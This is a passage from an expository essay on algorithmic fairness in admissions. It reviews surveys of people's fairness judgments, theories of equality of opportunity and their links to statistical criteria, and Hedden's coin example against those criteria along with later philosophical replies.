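An institution could instead ask the wider public. Recent surveys have mostly asked people to judge definitions or algorithms rather than to set utilities. Srivastava, Heidari and Krause (2019), in *Mathematical Notions vs. Human Perception of Fairness*, tested which of four definitions best matched people's judgments. They asked 100 online workers about each of two scenarios, predicting crime and predicting skin cancer.

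Each participant answered up to 20 questions. A question showed ten imaginary people, with their race, sex, actual outcomes, and the outcomes two algorithms had predicted for them. The participant chose the algorithm that seemed more discriminatory. A program selected each question based on the previous answers, because it would have taken hundreds of random questions to identify someone's preferred definition of fairness.

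The researchers had expected people to want equal error rates in predicting crime and equal accuracy in medicine. In both scenarios, participants' views best matched demographic parity, which here meant equal rates of positive predictions. This held even when the researchers explained the other definitions and calculated the relevant figures for participants, so the rule's simplicity probably does not fully explain the result.

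However, the design limits how far the result applies to selection. The two algorithms in each question were always equally accurate, so participants never had to accept more mistakes in exchange for parity. The regression criterion was not among the four definitions, so the experiment could not have found that people preferred it. And "positive" meant a prediction of crime or cancer, whereas in college admissions it would mean a place, which most applicants want.

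Other studies have found other preferences. Srivastava and colleagues describe a lending study by Saxena and colleagues that asked about the treatment of individuals instead of groups. Participants preferred that each applicant's chance of approval be proportional to the chance that they were the best choice. *Laypeople's Attitudes Towards Fair, Affirmative, and Discriminatory Decision-Making Algorithms* (2025) cites work by Cheng and colleagues in which people preferred equalized odds for predictions of child maltreatment, and work by Harrison and colleagues in which they preferred equal false positive rates for bail decisions. It also notes that views of fairness vary significantly between fields, and that researchers had rarely asked about algorithms that deliberately favor disadvantaged groups, the subject of its own study.

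What people know about the groups also affects their answers. Tong, Jung and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Perceptions of Fairness in AI Systems*, asked 85 people about an imaginary system that detects cancer in patients of two races. The survey had 28 questions, which varied how accurate a separate model was for each race and how much training data each race had. In one question, the separate models were 88 percent accurate for Race A and 78 percent for Race B. Participants rated the fairness of three combined systems on a scale from 1 to 7:

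- 88 percent accuracy for both races
- 83 percent accuracy for both races
- 88 percent accuracy for Race A and 78 percent for Race B

Participants preferred equal results when the separate models were equally accurate or when they did not know the models' accuracy. When accuracy differed, they tended to rate the system that kept the difference as fairer. The role of the training data is less clear. According to the paper's summary, participants accepted differences especially when these were consistent with an imbalance in the data, but according to its introduction, they found differences less acceptable when they attributed them to biased or imbalanced data collection.

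The participants came from a university's electrical engineering and computer science department, graduate dormitories and online groups for data scientists, so they may not represent the public. They also judged accuracy rather than how to divide scarce places. Still, the study gives some reason to doubt that people support parity in all circumstances. A survey about the pool might get different answers depending on whether it mentioned that the minority's success rate was lower, and whether it gave bad schools as the reason.

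### From opinion to verdict

Suppose a large, representative survey found that 70 percent of the public preferred equal selection rates. That would be good evidence of what people think. But to conclude that a college ought to adopt the rule, we would also need a premise connecting public opinion with what is fair or with what the college may do.

Srivastava and colleagues supply such a premise by arguing that the most appropriate definition is the one that "reflects people's idea of fairness in the given context". *Where Is the Normative Proof?* (2020) objects that their approach, although they call it descriptive, assumes that people are good judges of what is actually fair. If people are not, a definition that matches their judgments may reproduce their mistakes.

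The premise is more plausible when people know the relevant facts and consider both groups' interests. A careful judge might change their mind after learning that one group succeeds less often, so doing so isn't a sign of poor judgment. But if a survey never shows people a rule's drawbacks, we can't learn much from it about whether they would accept the rule after seeing them.

A different premise is that a public college should follow its citizens' wishes because they pay for it and live with the results. This gives the college a democratic reason to adopt the rule, whether or not the citizens are right about fairness. People can dispute this political principle, and it is particularly difficult to apply here because one group is much larger than the other. If all 500 applicants in the pool voted for whichever rule in the table gave their own group the most places, the regression criterion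 would win by 400 votes to 100.

People do not always vote for their own group's advantage, so it helps to check whether different groups give different answers, as Srivastava and colleagues also did. The college would have a much stronger reason to adopt a rule if both the majority and the minority favored it after seeing what they would lose under it than if only the majority did.

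## Matching criteria to theories of justice

A survey can show which rule people prefer, but not whether their reasons are good. Philosophers have developed such reasons into theories of justice, and since about 2016 several researchers have tried to work out which theory supports which fairness criterion. If they succeeded, a college could derive its criterion from the theory it accepts. Most of these attempts start from equality of opportunity, the ideal that people should compete for desirable positions on fair terms. Several versions of this ideal exist, which differ over what makes the terms fair.

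### Versions of equality of opportunity

Formal equality of opportunity, also known as "careers open to talents", requires that anyone may apply for a position and that the best-qualified applicant gets it. The ideal arose in opposition to guild privileges and to government posts that went to nobles and the king's friends. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Equality of Opportunity*, employers violate this ideal if they fill a job by lottery when they could have judged the applicants' merits at a reasonable cost. Formal equality is close to what Hunter and Schmidt called individualism. It sets no requirements for how applicants became qualified.

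The philosopher Bernard Williams illustrated the problem in 1962 with an imaginary society ruled by hereditary warriors. Reformers open the warrior class to anyone who passes a test of military skill, but only the children of the rich pass, because nobody else gets enough to eat. Even if the test is perfectly accurate, one can object that poor children never had a chance to develop the skill.

John Rawls's "fair equality of opportunity" answers this complaint. It requires that people with the same native talent and willingness to use it have the same prospects of success, whatever their family background. If rich parents hire fencing tutors, society has to give equally talented poor children an equivalent advantage. According to the encyclopedia entry, this could require a great deal of interference in family life, though a state could partly meet the requirement by spending more on poor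 children's schools.

The economist John Roemer (2002), in *Equality of opportunity*, divides the causes of a person's success into circumstances, effort and policy. Circumstances are whatever society does not hold people responsible for, such as their parents' social class, while effort is whatever it does hold them responsible for. A good policy makes people's success depend, as far as possible, only on their effort.

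But circumstances also influence effort, since children may leave school early because their schools are bad. Roemer therefore compares each person only with others in the same circumstances, a group he calls a type, and measures effort by rank within the type. In his example, effort ranges evenly from 1 to 2 in an advantaged type and from 0.25 to 1.25 in a disadvantaged one. A person in the disadvantaged type whose effort is 1.25 has tried harder than everyone else in that type, but would be ahead of only a quarter of the advantaged type.

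No policy is likely to equalize results at every rank. Roemer's usual compromise is to take the lowest result of any type at each rank and choose the policy that maximizes the average of these results. Suppose a state can choose among three ways of dividing its school budget. The types are the same size, and half of each type makes a low effort and half a high one. The table gives later wages in thousands of dollars.

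| | Policy A | Policy B | Policy C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disadvantaged, low effort | 20 | 24 | 27 |
| Disadvantaged, high effort | 30 | 42 | 31 |
| Advantaged, low effort | 40 | 36 | 33 |
| Advantaged, high effort | 70 | 52 | 45 |
| Average wage | 40 | 38.5 | 34 |
| Lowest wage | 20 | 24 | 27 |
| Average of the worse-off type's wages at each rank | 25 | 33 | 29 |

A utilitarian, who wants the highest total, chooses A. Someone who cares only about the worst-off person chooses C. Roemer chooses B, which does the most for disadvantaged people who try hard, and he accepts the remaining gap between high and low effort within each type.

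Roemer's idea can lead to equal selection rates in the pool of 500. If group membership is the circumstance, the test score stands for effort and the result is a place at the college, then people at the same rank in their groups must have the same chance of getting in. The college would have to take the top 20 percent of each group, whereas equal rates alone would also let it choose at random within each group. But Roemer's own examples are about school budgets and medical care, and the result changes if the college treats something other than group membership as the circumstance.

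### What a college wants to know and what it observes

Friedler, Scheidegger and Venkatasubramanian (2016), in *On the (im)possibility of fairness*, connect criteria to beliefs about measurement. This is the framework that Hertweck and colleagues later extended. It separates three things:

- the construct space, which contains the qualities the college would like to base its decision on, such as perseverance
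- the observed space, which contains what it can measure, such as answers to a questionnaire about perseverance
- the decision space, which contains its decisions

Two applicants with nearly the same perseverance are close in the construct space, but they may be far apart in the observed space if one of them misunderstood the questionnaire. Friedler and colleagues call a procedure fair if people who are close in the construct space receive similar decisions. Nobody can see the construct space, so a college has to assume something about it.

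One possible assumption, "what you see is what you get", is that distances between people are almost the same in the construct and observed spaces. Under this assumption, a procedure that treats people with similar measurements similarly is fair. If two applicants' real abilities differ by 0.1, and measurement and the decision procedure each distort the distance between them by at most 0.05, their treatment can differ by at most 0.1 + 0.05 + 0.05 = 0.2.

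Even then, a yes-or-no decision cannot be fair in this sense. At the common cutoff of .71, the college rejects an applicant who scores .70 and admits one who scores .72. Friedler and colleagues prove that any procedure with a fixed set of separate outcomes will treat some nearly identical people differently. The college could avoid this by letting each applicant's chance of admission rise gradually with the score, but it would then admit some weaker applicants over stronger ones.

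The opposite assumption is "we're all equal", which means that all groups have nearly the same distribution of the qualities in the construct space. Any large gap in the observed space must then come from the way the college measures people. Friedler and colleagues measure unequal treatment of groups with a ratio:

group skew = distortion of distances between groups / distortion of distances within groups

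If the groups are alike in the construct space and a rule gives them similar decisions, the distance between the groups hardly changes, so the skew stays low. Assuming the groups are alike, rules such as equal selection rates prevent discrimination. Ranking people by their measurements would carry the distortion in those measurements into the decisions.

The assumption can be a claim of fact or a moral principle. A college might believe that the groups are equally able, or it might hold that it should treat them as equally able because the differences come from things outside the applicants' control, such as bad schools. Friedler and colleagues treat both readings as one axiom because the mathematics is the same. But evidence that the groups differ in preparation would refute the claim of fact without refuting the moral principle.

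Many other assumptions are also possible. A college that thought half of the gap in the pool's scores was real would add half a point to minority scores, which would give the minority about 10 places instead of 4 or 20. Friedler and colleagues show that when biased measurement widens a real difference, equal selection rates discriminate against the group that performs better, while ranking by measurements discriminates against the other group.

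Research suggests that some verbal questions on the SAT work differently for African American test takers. That is a reason to doubt that scores accurately reflect the qualities the college wants to measure, but it does not show that the groups are equal in those qualities.

Friedler and colleagues' main conclusion holds despite these objections, because a college that ranks by scores without examining them still assumes something about the scores. *The (Im)possibility of Fairness*, the 2021 version of their paper, states the conclusion as "Every automated system encodes a value judgment." However, part of what a college must assume is factual, and researchers can investigate it.

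### Effort, desert and luck

Heidari, Gummadi and colleagues (2018), in *A Moral Framework for Understanding of Fair ML*, derive the criteria from equality of opportunity itself. They divide a person's features into those for which society holds the person accountable and those for which it does not. Each person deserves a certain benefit on the basis of the accountable features and actually receives some benefit from the decision. The difference is the person's advantage:

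advantage = benefit received − benefit deserved

An imperfect prediction always gives some people more than they deserve and others less. The version of the ideal that Heidari and colleagues call Rawlsian requires these errors to fall evenly on people who deserve the same. For any two groups A and B, every level of desert d and every amount u,

P(advantage ≤ u | group A, desert d) = P(advantage ≤ u | group B, desert d)

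Equalized odds follows from this. Suppose a place is worth 1 and a rejection 0, and that people who would succeed deserve a place and people who would fail do not.

1. A person who would succeed deserves 1. Her advantage is 0 if the college admits her and −1 if it rejects her.
2. That advantage has the same distribution in both groups only if people who would succeed have the same chance of selection in both.
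3. A person who would fail deserves 0. His advantage is 1 if the college admits him and 0 if it rejects him.
4. That advantage has the same distribution in both groups only if people who would fail also have the same chance of selection in both.

At the common cutoff in the pool, minority applicants who deserve a place on this assumption are much more likely to end up with an advantage of −1 than majority applicants who deserve one. The derivation yields both halves of equalized odds, only one of which is Cole's criterion.

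Changing what people deserve, or what counts as the benefit, produces other criteria:

| Criterion | What each person deserves | What each person receives |
|---|---|---|
| Equal selection rates | the same as everyone else | a place or a rejection |
| Equalized odds | a place if they would succeed | a place or a rejection |
| Equal accuracy | the same as everyone else | the error in their prediction |
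| Equal success rates among those selected, and among those rejected | what the prediction states | success or failure |

The row for equal accuracy shows a defect in that criterion. Equal accuracy treats overpaying one employee and underpaying another as the same error, although the first employee gains and the second loses.

The last row is a stronger form of predictive parity. Heidari and colleagues connect it with luck egalitarianism, the view that inequalities are unjust when they come from luck and acceptable when they come from choice. Following Roemer, they compare people by rank within their group. In their example, two women have 5 and 3 years of education, and two men have 7 and 5. The Rawlsian version requires the woman and the man with 5 years to have the same job prospects. Under the luck egalitarian version, the woman with 5 years has the same prospects as the man with 7, because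 each ranks first among applicants of the same sex, and the man with 5 years may get a worse job than she does.

This comparison of ranks mostly disappears in the derivation of the stronger predictive parity. Heidari and colleagues reason that a yes-or-no prediction has only two values, so there are only two ranks. But people with the same rank in their own groups get the same prediction only if the groups' selection rates are equal. At the common cutoff, a majority applicant who outscores 90 percent of her group gets a place, while a minority applicant who outscores 90 percent of his does not. Roemer's method would compare these two people, but predictive parity compares selected people only with other selected people. Its link to luck egalitarianism is therefore weaker than the proof suggests.

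The assumption that people deserve to be treated according to their predictions also needs defending. Heidari and colleagues point to drunk driving, where the law punishes drivers for the risk they create even though only some of them crash. Their other example is an online course in which a program predicts whether students are likely to pass an oral exam. A student who fails must wait a year to try again, and the prediction depends on how the student has studied. In that case, it makes sense to want a "pass" prediction to be equally reliable for everyone. College admission is different because the place itself is valuable, and an applicant's score may depend on her school as much as on her choices.

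They also use their framework to reinterpret the impossibility theorems. Equalized odds assumes that people with the same outcome are equally deserving, while predictive parity assumes this of people with the same prediction. Usually at most one of these assumptions is acceptable in a given setting, so they think there is often no need to satisfy both criteria. This makes the theorems less troubling for someone who has settled what people deserve. But a college that gives some weight to an applicant's record and some to her eventual success still faces the conflict.

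Heidari and colleagues warn that using a criterion whose moral assumptions do not hold can do serious harm. They tested this on data about crime in 1,994 American communities. One model maximized the average welfare of the worse-off group, and another reduced the gap in prediction errors between mostly white communities and the rest. The second model nearly eliminated the gap but left the disadvantaged group much worse off. The researchers state that they made up the welfare formulas for illustration, so the experiment shows that such harm is possible but not that it is common.

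### Philosophers and real tests

In a chapter of Dorans and Cook's *Fairness in Educational Assessment and Measurement* (2016), Rebecca Zwick and Neil Dorans start instead from actual disputes about tests and ask what Aristotle, Robert Nozick and Rawls would have thought of them.

The first dispute concerned admissions at the University of California, Berkeley. In 1999 civil rights groups sued on behalf of more than 750 black, Latino and Filipino American applicants, objecting to the weight Berkeley gave test scores and the extra credit it gave for Advanced Placement courses, college-level classes that many of these applicants' high schools were less likely to offer.

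Aristotle thought the best flutes should go to the best flute players, because flutes exist to be played well. By the same reasoning, university places should go to those who best serve the university's purpose. Grades and scores are the right basis if that purpose is scholarship, but race and class may matter too if it includes preparing leaders for every part of society. Nozick, a libertarian, thought any distribution is just if it results from just acquisitions and voluntary exchanges. On his view, applicants may use whatever advantages their families legitimately bought, and a university may choose students as it likes, even by auction. Rawls asked what rules people would choose if they did not know their own place in society, and he accepted inequalities in wealth and position only if they benefit the least advantaged. Zwick and Dorans think he would probably have sided with the applicants.

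The second dispute was about a Florida high school graduation test. After three rounds of testing, 2 percent of white students and 20 percent of black students had failed. Libertarians do not normally object to unequal opportunities, but Florida had forced black children into separate and inferior schools. Zwick and Dorans therefore think that even Nozick might have regarded the white students' better education as an unjust gain that called for a remedy. His theory permits almost any rule in the Berkeley case but may require compensation in Florida, because the histories of the two cases differ.

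The third dispute was about National Merit Scholarships, for which about 1.5 million students take a test and roughly 16,000 become semifinalists. Each state receives semifinalists in proportion to its share of the country's graduating seniors, so a state with 2 percent of them gets about 320. The qualifying score therefore differs by state, and one published list had 203 for West Virginia and 222 for Virginia. This is a proportional rule with separate cutoffs, which many people reject when the groups are racial.

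The program made no such adjustment for sex. Girls outnumbered boys among the test takers and had better grades, but fewer girls than boys became semifinalists. After a complaint in 1994, the sponsors added a writing test, which helped girls' scores but did not close the gap. Zwick and Dorans ask whether a fair share for girls would be half of the semifinalists, the same as their share of the test takers, or even more because of their grades. An Aristotelian would object to adjustments by state or by sex. A libertarian student might also call the state quotas an unfair obstacle, but a libertarian sponsor could answer that it may give away its own money however it likes.

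Zwick and Dorans prefer Rawls's concern with opportunity but doubt that any philosophy can settle such cases conclusively. Their examples support this doubt, since two of the three philosophers favor different rules depending on the university's purpose, the history of the schools, or whose liberty is in question.

### One theory, several criteria

The fairness criterion that Rawls's principle supports also depends on the facts. Suppose a medical school fills its 100 places from the pool and wants, following Rawls, to do the most for the least advantaged, whom it takes to be patients in poor areas. The regression criterion yields 76 successful graduates and equal selection rates yield 74. If all graduates are equally likely to work in poor areas, the school should follow the regression criterion. Now suppose that 10 percent of majority graduates and 30 percent of minority graduates choose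 to work there. The regression criterion then provides about 8 doctors for poor areas and equal selection rates provide about 10, so the same principle supports equal selection rates.

Sometimes the theory itself can be read in more than one way. Heidari and colleagues equate formal equality of opportunity with removing race and sex from the data, which would make it a form of qualified individualism. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy entry concludes that an employer who uses race as an accurate and inexpensive predictor does not violate the formal ideal as the entry defines it, which is closer to unqualified individualism. The label "Rawlsian" is also ambiguous. Heidari and colleagues use it for a rule under which talent and ambition justify unequal results, as in fair equality of opportunity. Zwick and Dorans emphasize Rawls's view that nobody deserves a reward for talent or even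 for effort, since both depend on luck. Both readings have a basis in Rawls, but they could lead a college to admit different people.

People with different theories can also support the same criterion. Equal selection rates may appeal to someone who thinks the groups are equally able and to someone who compares people by rank, as Roemer does. Binns (2017), in *Fairness in Machine Learning*, gives a third reason when he suggests that airport security should perhaps search every group at the same rate, even if the groups differ in risk, because it matters to social solidarity that no group bears most of the searches. If research proved that the groups differ, people who supported equal rates because they believed the groups equal would lose their reason, but people who care about solidarity would not.

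A later paper, *On the Apparent Conflict Between Individual and Group Fairness* (Binns, 2019), argues that even the contrast between treating individuals alike and treating groups alike is mostly superficial. Suppose an admissions panel concludes that adversity lowers the average SAT score of applicants from one group by 100 points. The panel could require equal selection rates, or it could keep a rule about individuals and treat a 1500 from that group as similar to a 1600 from the other. Both policies rest on the same belief about disadvantage.

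The example pool supports this up to a point, since adding one point to every minority score selects the same 100 people as equal selection rates. But if the next year's minority applicants scored higher, a fixed adjustment like Darlington's bonus would give the minority more places, while equal rates would not. The panel could reduce the adjustment if it thought the disadvantage had shrunk. If scores had risen only because the applicants worked harder, the panel would have no reason to reduce it and would have to decide whether it cared about individuals' merits or the groups' shares. Friedler and colleagues argue in the 2021 version of their paper that individual and group rules serve fundamentally different goals. The example suggests that they are right about some of the rules' supporters and that Binns is right about others.

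### Whole societies and single decisions

Zwick and Dorans note that the three philosophies they discuss are "ideal theories", which describe a perfectly just society. A college makes only one of the many decisions that shape a person's life, and it does so in a society that falls well short of the ideal. A principle meant for society as a whole may not apply to each decision made within it.

Two equally good colleges might have the same applicants, none of whom gets into both. One might admit 10 percent of the minority and 20 percent of the majority, and the other 30 percent and 20 percent. Neither would have equal selection rates, yet 40 percent of each group would get a place. If equality of opportunity is about people's overall prospects, the two colleges together may satisfy it even though each fails a test of equal selection rates. Conversely, every college could select at equal rates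 from its own applicants while minority students had worse overall prospects because their schools discouraged them and they applied to fewer colleges.

Fair equality of opportunity is especially hard to apply to a single admissions decision. Suppose native talent and ambition are the same in both groups, and bad schools explain the whole gap in scores. The gap is unjust under Rawls's principle, but the direct remedy is better schools. Whether a college may use separate cutoffs in the meantime depends on how the principle relates to formal equality. The encyclopedia entry describes a society in which two equally wealthy groups discriminate against each other whenever they can. The effects cancel out, so equally talented people have equal prospects even though no employer judges applicants on their merits. Someone who thinks equal prospects are enough could accept separate cutoffs to offset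 bad schools, but someone who thinks each competition must also be fair in itself could not.

The criteria also leave out some of a college's choices. *Distributive Justice and Fairness Metrics in Automated Decision-making (2021)* distinguishes prediction from allocation and finds that discussions of algorithms often neglect who should get how much. A college that accurately predicts a student will struggle could reject her, or it could admit her and pay for a tutor. Green (2021), in *Escaping the Impossibility of Fairness*, argues that the usual approach looks at isolated decisions and so misses the social conditions around them. He calls for a move from formal to substantive fairness, which would mean asking how an algorithm can contribute to wider reform. This advice is useful for a government, but an admissions office with 100 places and 500 applicants still needs a rule for this year,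 even if it also lobbies for better schools.

Binns uses the philosopher Michael Walzer's idea that different areas of life have their own standards of justice. A test can be a fair way to award a job, but it would be an unfair way to grant the right to vote, even if everyone had an equal chance to take it, because voting should not depend on talent or effort. Walzer's idea explains why a criterion that suits hiring may be wrong for airport searches. It is less helpful when people disagree about which area a decision belongs to. For example, a place at a state university is partly a prize for achievement and partly a public service that every taxpayer helps fund.

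### What a match can settle

Suppose one member of an admissions committee favors equalized odds and another favors equal selection rates. Heidari and colleagues' table shows that they disagree about whether applicants who would succeed deserve more than those who would fail. They can then look at why students fail. If many fail because they have to work long hours to pay the rent, the defender of equalized odds has to explain why poverty should make an applicant less deserving. If most fail because they do not study, her colleague has to explain why that should make no difference. Either of them might reasonably change sides after considering this, whereas comparing formulas gave them little reason to.

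The committee would still have to decide what counts as a circumstance. Heidari and colleagues leave this to experts and the people affected, and cite Roemer's earlier proposal that each society decide democratically. Natural talent is one of the hardest cases. Rawls's fair equality of opportunity allows talent to affect who succeeds, while Roemer thinks it arguably belongs with race and parents' income as something nobody is responsible for. If he is right, ranking applicants by predicted performance rewards luck even within a single group, and adjusting the cutoffs between groups will not correct that.

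## Whether moral argument can rule a criterion out

People who disagree about justice in general may still agree that a particular procedure is fair. If that procedure violates a criterion, then fairness cannot always require the criterion. In *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021), the philosopher Brian Hedden applies this method to eleven statistical criteria, including equal selection rates, Thorndike's rule and Cole's criterion. He concludes that fair prediction requires none of them, except perhaps calibration within groups.

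The argument concerns predictions and only secondarily the decisions people base on them. It addresses only unfairness to an individual because of her group. An interviewer who marks an applicant down for poor eye contact may treat her unfairly in some other way.

### Coins and rooms

Suppose each person in a population receives a coin at random. The coins are biased, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. Each person is also randomly assigned to room A or room B. Everyone will toss their coin once, and a program has to predict the results. It reads each label and reports that number as the person's score. It predicts heads if the score is above .5 and tails if it is below .5.

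Hedden considers this program perfectly fair. It ignores the rooms and uses the one relevant fact about each coin, and no other method could be expected to predict as well.

Room A has 12 people with coins labeled .75 and 8 with coins labeled .125. Room B has 10 people with coins labeled .6 and 10 with coins labeled .4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as labeled. In room A, 9 of the first 12 coins and 1 of the other 8 land heads. In room B, 6 of the first 10 and 4 of the other 10 do. Each room therefore has 10 heads and 10 tails.

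If heads counts as success and a prediction of heads as selection, the results are:

| What the criterion compares | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| Selection rate | 60% | 50% |
| Selection rate / success rate (Thorndike's rule) | 1.2 | 1.0 |
| Chance of selection for those who succeed (Cole's criterion) | 90% | 60% |
| Chance of selection for those who fail | 30% | 40% |
| Success rate of those selected (predictive parity) | 75% | 60% |
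| Failure rate of those rejected | 87.5% | 60% |
| Wrong predictions | 20% | 40% |
| False positive rate / false negative rate | 3 | 1 |
| Average score of those who succeed | .69 | .52 |
| Average score of those who fail | .31 | .48 |

Each of the ten criteria requires a figure to be the same in both rooms, but the figures differ in every case. The impossibility theorems do not explain this, because both rooms have the same success rate.

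The gaps arise because room A's coins are easier to predict. The program mispredicts a quarter of the .75 coins and an eighth of the .125 coins, but about 40 percent of the coins in room B. As in Borsboom and colleagues' example, error rates depend on how many people in a group are close to the dividing line.

Hedden then replaces the coins with ordinary behavior, such as repaying a loan. If a program's scores match borrowers' true chances of repaying, even if past injustice helped determine those chances, and the borrowers are sent to two rooms at random, the same ten criteria can fail depending on who ends up where. The borrowers may have complaints about society, but the program has wronged none of them because of their room.

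### Why calibration survives

Calibration within groups cannot fail in the coin example. Of the people with a score of .75, 75 percent get heads in either room, because that is what the label means. An example like this can only rule criteria out, so it does not prove that fairness requires calibration. In favor of calibration, Hedden argues that without it, the same score would indicate a different chance of success depending on the person's group, so anyone who relied on the scores would seem to treat people differently because of their group. Elzayn and Goldin add that miscalibrated scores give a decision maker an incentive to take group membership into account.

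Some criteria outside Hedden's list also hold in the two rooms. The labels are right on average in each room, as the regression criterion requires, and everyone faces the same cutoff of .5, as the equal-risk rule requires. Eva's base rate tracking holds too, since the average score and the success rate are both 50 percent in each room. The example therefore does not rule out the main individualist rules, though it counts against predictive parity, which resembles them.

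Hedden's coin example does not settle the dispute between the two kinds of individualist that Hunter and Schmidt describe. In a variation of the example, the coins have no labels, but every coin in room A has a .1 chance of heads and every coin in room B has a .3 chance. To produce calibrated scores, the program has to consider which room each person is in. If it ignored the rooms and they were the same size, it would give everyone a score of .2, twice the true chance in room A. An unqualified individualist would use the rooms, but a qualified individualist would refuse if they stood for races. Hedden allows that this may be a real dilemma, but would be inclined to give up blindness to groups before calibration.

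The philosopher Lily Hu (2024) questions whether calibration guarantees what its defenders say it does. In *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, Hu imagines a program that gives a risk score of 8, meaning an 80 percent chance of some outcome. Among people with this score, the outcome occurs for 80 percent of both black people and white people, and for 80 percent of both 20-year-olds and 35-year-olds. But it occurs for 92.5 percent of men and only 67.5 percent of women.

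Suppose Emily, a white woman aged 20, has a score of 8. Her chance is 80 percent if we judge by her race or her age, 67.5 percent if we judge by her sex, and 70 percent if we judge by all three. Deciding which group to use is what philosophers call the reference class problem. A program can be calibrated for every possible group only if it predicts perfectly. The problem does not arise with the coins, because the label already contains everything relevant to the prediction.

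Hu is right that calibration by race does not ensure that any two people with the same score have the same prospects. Checking calibration can still be useful, and Hu leaves open that it might have another justification. But as with proportional shares, somebody has to choose which groups count. Loi and Heitz (2022) argue in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?* that violating calibration is unfair in some contexts but not in others, so a persuasive example from one context may not apply elsewhere.

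### Groups with a history

An obvious reply to Hedden is that race and sex, unlike membership in room B, have been grounds for oppression and influence both how people behave and the information a program has about them. Hedden acknowledges these differences but needs only one fair procedure that violates a criterion to show that fairness does not always require it. That reasoning is valid, but it leaves open a narrower rule that fairness requires equal error rates only between groups with a certain kind of history.

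In *People are not coins*, Viganò, Hertweck and colleagues (2022) defend a narrower rule on different grounds. They compare Hedden's argument to finding a healthy red whale. The whale proves that whales in general need not be blue to be healthy, but one species might still need to be. They think the important distinction is whether a prediction is based on a person's own record or on other people's. A car insurer could set a driver's premium using her own accidents or those of other people her age. The second method fails to treat her as an individual, which they consider wrong unless something justifies it. Even if greater accuracy justifies it, fairness might also require that the harm from errors be proportionate across groups, and equalized odds might express that requirement.

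They show only that such a requirement is possible. Their division between kinds of data also seems less important than the difference between races and random rooms. Even if the program in Hedden's loan example had learned from thousands of other borrowers, customers sorted into rooms at random would have no complaint about their room.

Random sorting also rarely produces large gaps between large groups. If each room had 10,000 people and chance had divided the same mix of coins between the rooms, their error rates would usually be within two percentage points of each other. A large gap between races in real data therefore almost certainly has a cause other than chance, which is worth looking for even if the gap itself is not unfair.

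The legal scholar Deborah Hellman reached a similar position before Hedden's paper appeared. In *Measuring Algorithmic Fairness* (2020), she argues that a difference between groups in the ratio of false positive to false negative rates is not itself unfair but is a reason to suspect unfairness, because the data may be biased or the program may be compounding an earlier injustice. Hedden also accepts that violations of the criteria can be evidence of unfairness.

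In the pool of 500, with a common cutoff, this ratio is about .18 for the majority and .02 for the minority. Since the college uses one regression line and one cutoff, the difference comes entirely from the minority's lower average score. The difference gives the college a reason to ask why the scores are lower, but it would be the same whether the cause was bad schools or biased test questions.

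According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, Babic and Johnson King argued in 2025 that fairness requires a decision maker to care equally about each group, and they treat a difference in this ratio between groups as initial evidence that the decision maker does not. Suppose an employer accepts many failures among men to avoid missing a capable man, but will not take the same risk for women. The ratios would differ, and so would the employer's concern for the two groups. But in the coin rooms, the ratios differ even though nobody cares more about one room than the other.

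Seth Lazar and Jake Stone argue in *On the Site of Predictive Justice* (2023) that predictions are subject to standards of justice separate from those for decisions. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, they hold that a model is unfair if it is less accurate for a disadvantaged group and its makers could improve it without unreasonably compromising predictions for advantaged groups. They are especially concerned about cases where past injustice caused the lower accuracy.

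Lazar and Stone can accept Hedden's verdict on the coins because, although predictions are worse in room B, its members are not a disadvantaged group and nobody could improve the predictions. They could still condemn a college whose test produced the same figures for two races if a better test was available. Cole made a similar complaint about colleges that fail to look for better tests. Lazar and Stone's standard depends on facts that the table omits, and on a judgment about how much accuracy the advantaged group should give up.

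Background injustice may not explain every case either. *Evidence Without Injustice* (2025) compares two algorithms that both track crime patterns, burden some demographic groups more than others, and operate under structural injustice. It argues that existing theories, including statistical criteria and predictive justice, cannot fully explain why the two still seem morally different.

### The judgment behind the example

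Hedden's argument has three steps:

1. Predicting from the labels is perfectly fair.
2. This method violates ten of the criteria.
3. Fair prediction therefore does not always require any of those ten.

The first step of the argument is a moral judgment, and arithmetic establishes the second. The argument therefore supports the claim from the 1970s that statistics alone cannot choose a criterion. It also counts against the view that all criteria are equally defensible once people admit that values are involved. Anyone who thinks fair prediction requires equal error rates between any two groups has to say that the program wrongs people in room B, which is hard to believe.

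However, the judgment about coins may not carry over to students. A defender of Cole's criterion would compare people whose coins land the same way, rather than people whose coins have the same label. This comparison seems unreasonable for coins, because landing heads is luck, but it is more reasonable for two students who would both succeed through hard work.

The loan example partly answers this objection, since repaying a loan can also take effort. If people are assigned to rooms at random, borrowers who would repay may have different chances of getting a loan in each room without being treated unfairly because of their room. A defender of Cole's criterion therefore has to say which groups it covers and why their members have a claim that people in random rooms lack. The groups' history may give them that claim, but only a moral argument can show that it does.

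### Predictions and places

Hellman denies that equal accuracy is a good measure of fairness, because it concerns what to believe about people, while fairness usually concerns how to act. In one example, a mother finds a bat in the house where her baby sleeps. The doctor thinks the baby is very unlikely to have rabies but recommends treatment, because untreated rabies is fatal. In another, a juror is 75 percent sure that a man punched someone. She should acquit him in a criminal trial but hold him liable in a civil one, because the consequences of a mistake are different. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz, in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, likewise argue that fairness is about how decisions affect people's lives.

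Hedden replies that a belief can be objectionable even if nobody acts on it. He alludes to an incident in 1995, when a woman asked the African American historian John Hope Franklin to fetch her coat while he was hosting a dinner at his club. Many people would find her assumption that he worked there offensive even if she had kept it to herself.

A hiring decision can also be fair in its prediction but unfair in its allocation, or the reverse. Beigang (2022) gives an example of each in *On the Advantages of Distinguishing Between Predictive and Allocative Fairness*. In one, an employer wrongly believes that women cannot work hard but hires a woman anyway because her record is so much better than her rival's. The employer's prediction is biased, although the job goes to the right person. In the other, an employer correctly predicts that applicants whose parents work at the company will be more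 productive. Few non-Christian applicants have such parents, because many are children of recent immigrants. The prediction is accurate, but by a Rawlsian standard the employer distributes jobs unjustly.

In Beigang's admissions example, one of the four applicants with dyslexia would succeed at university, as would two of the four without. The program admits exactly those three people, so its predictions satisfy equalized odds. If dyslexia should not affect anyone's chance of admission, the result is still unfair, and better predictions would not help. The university would have to use a different cutoff for applicants with dyslexia.

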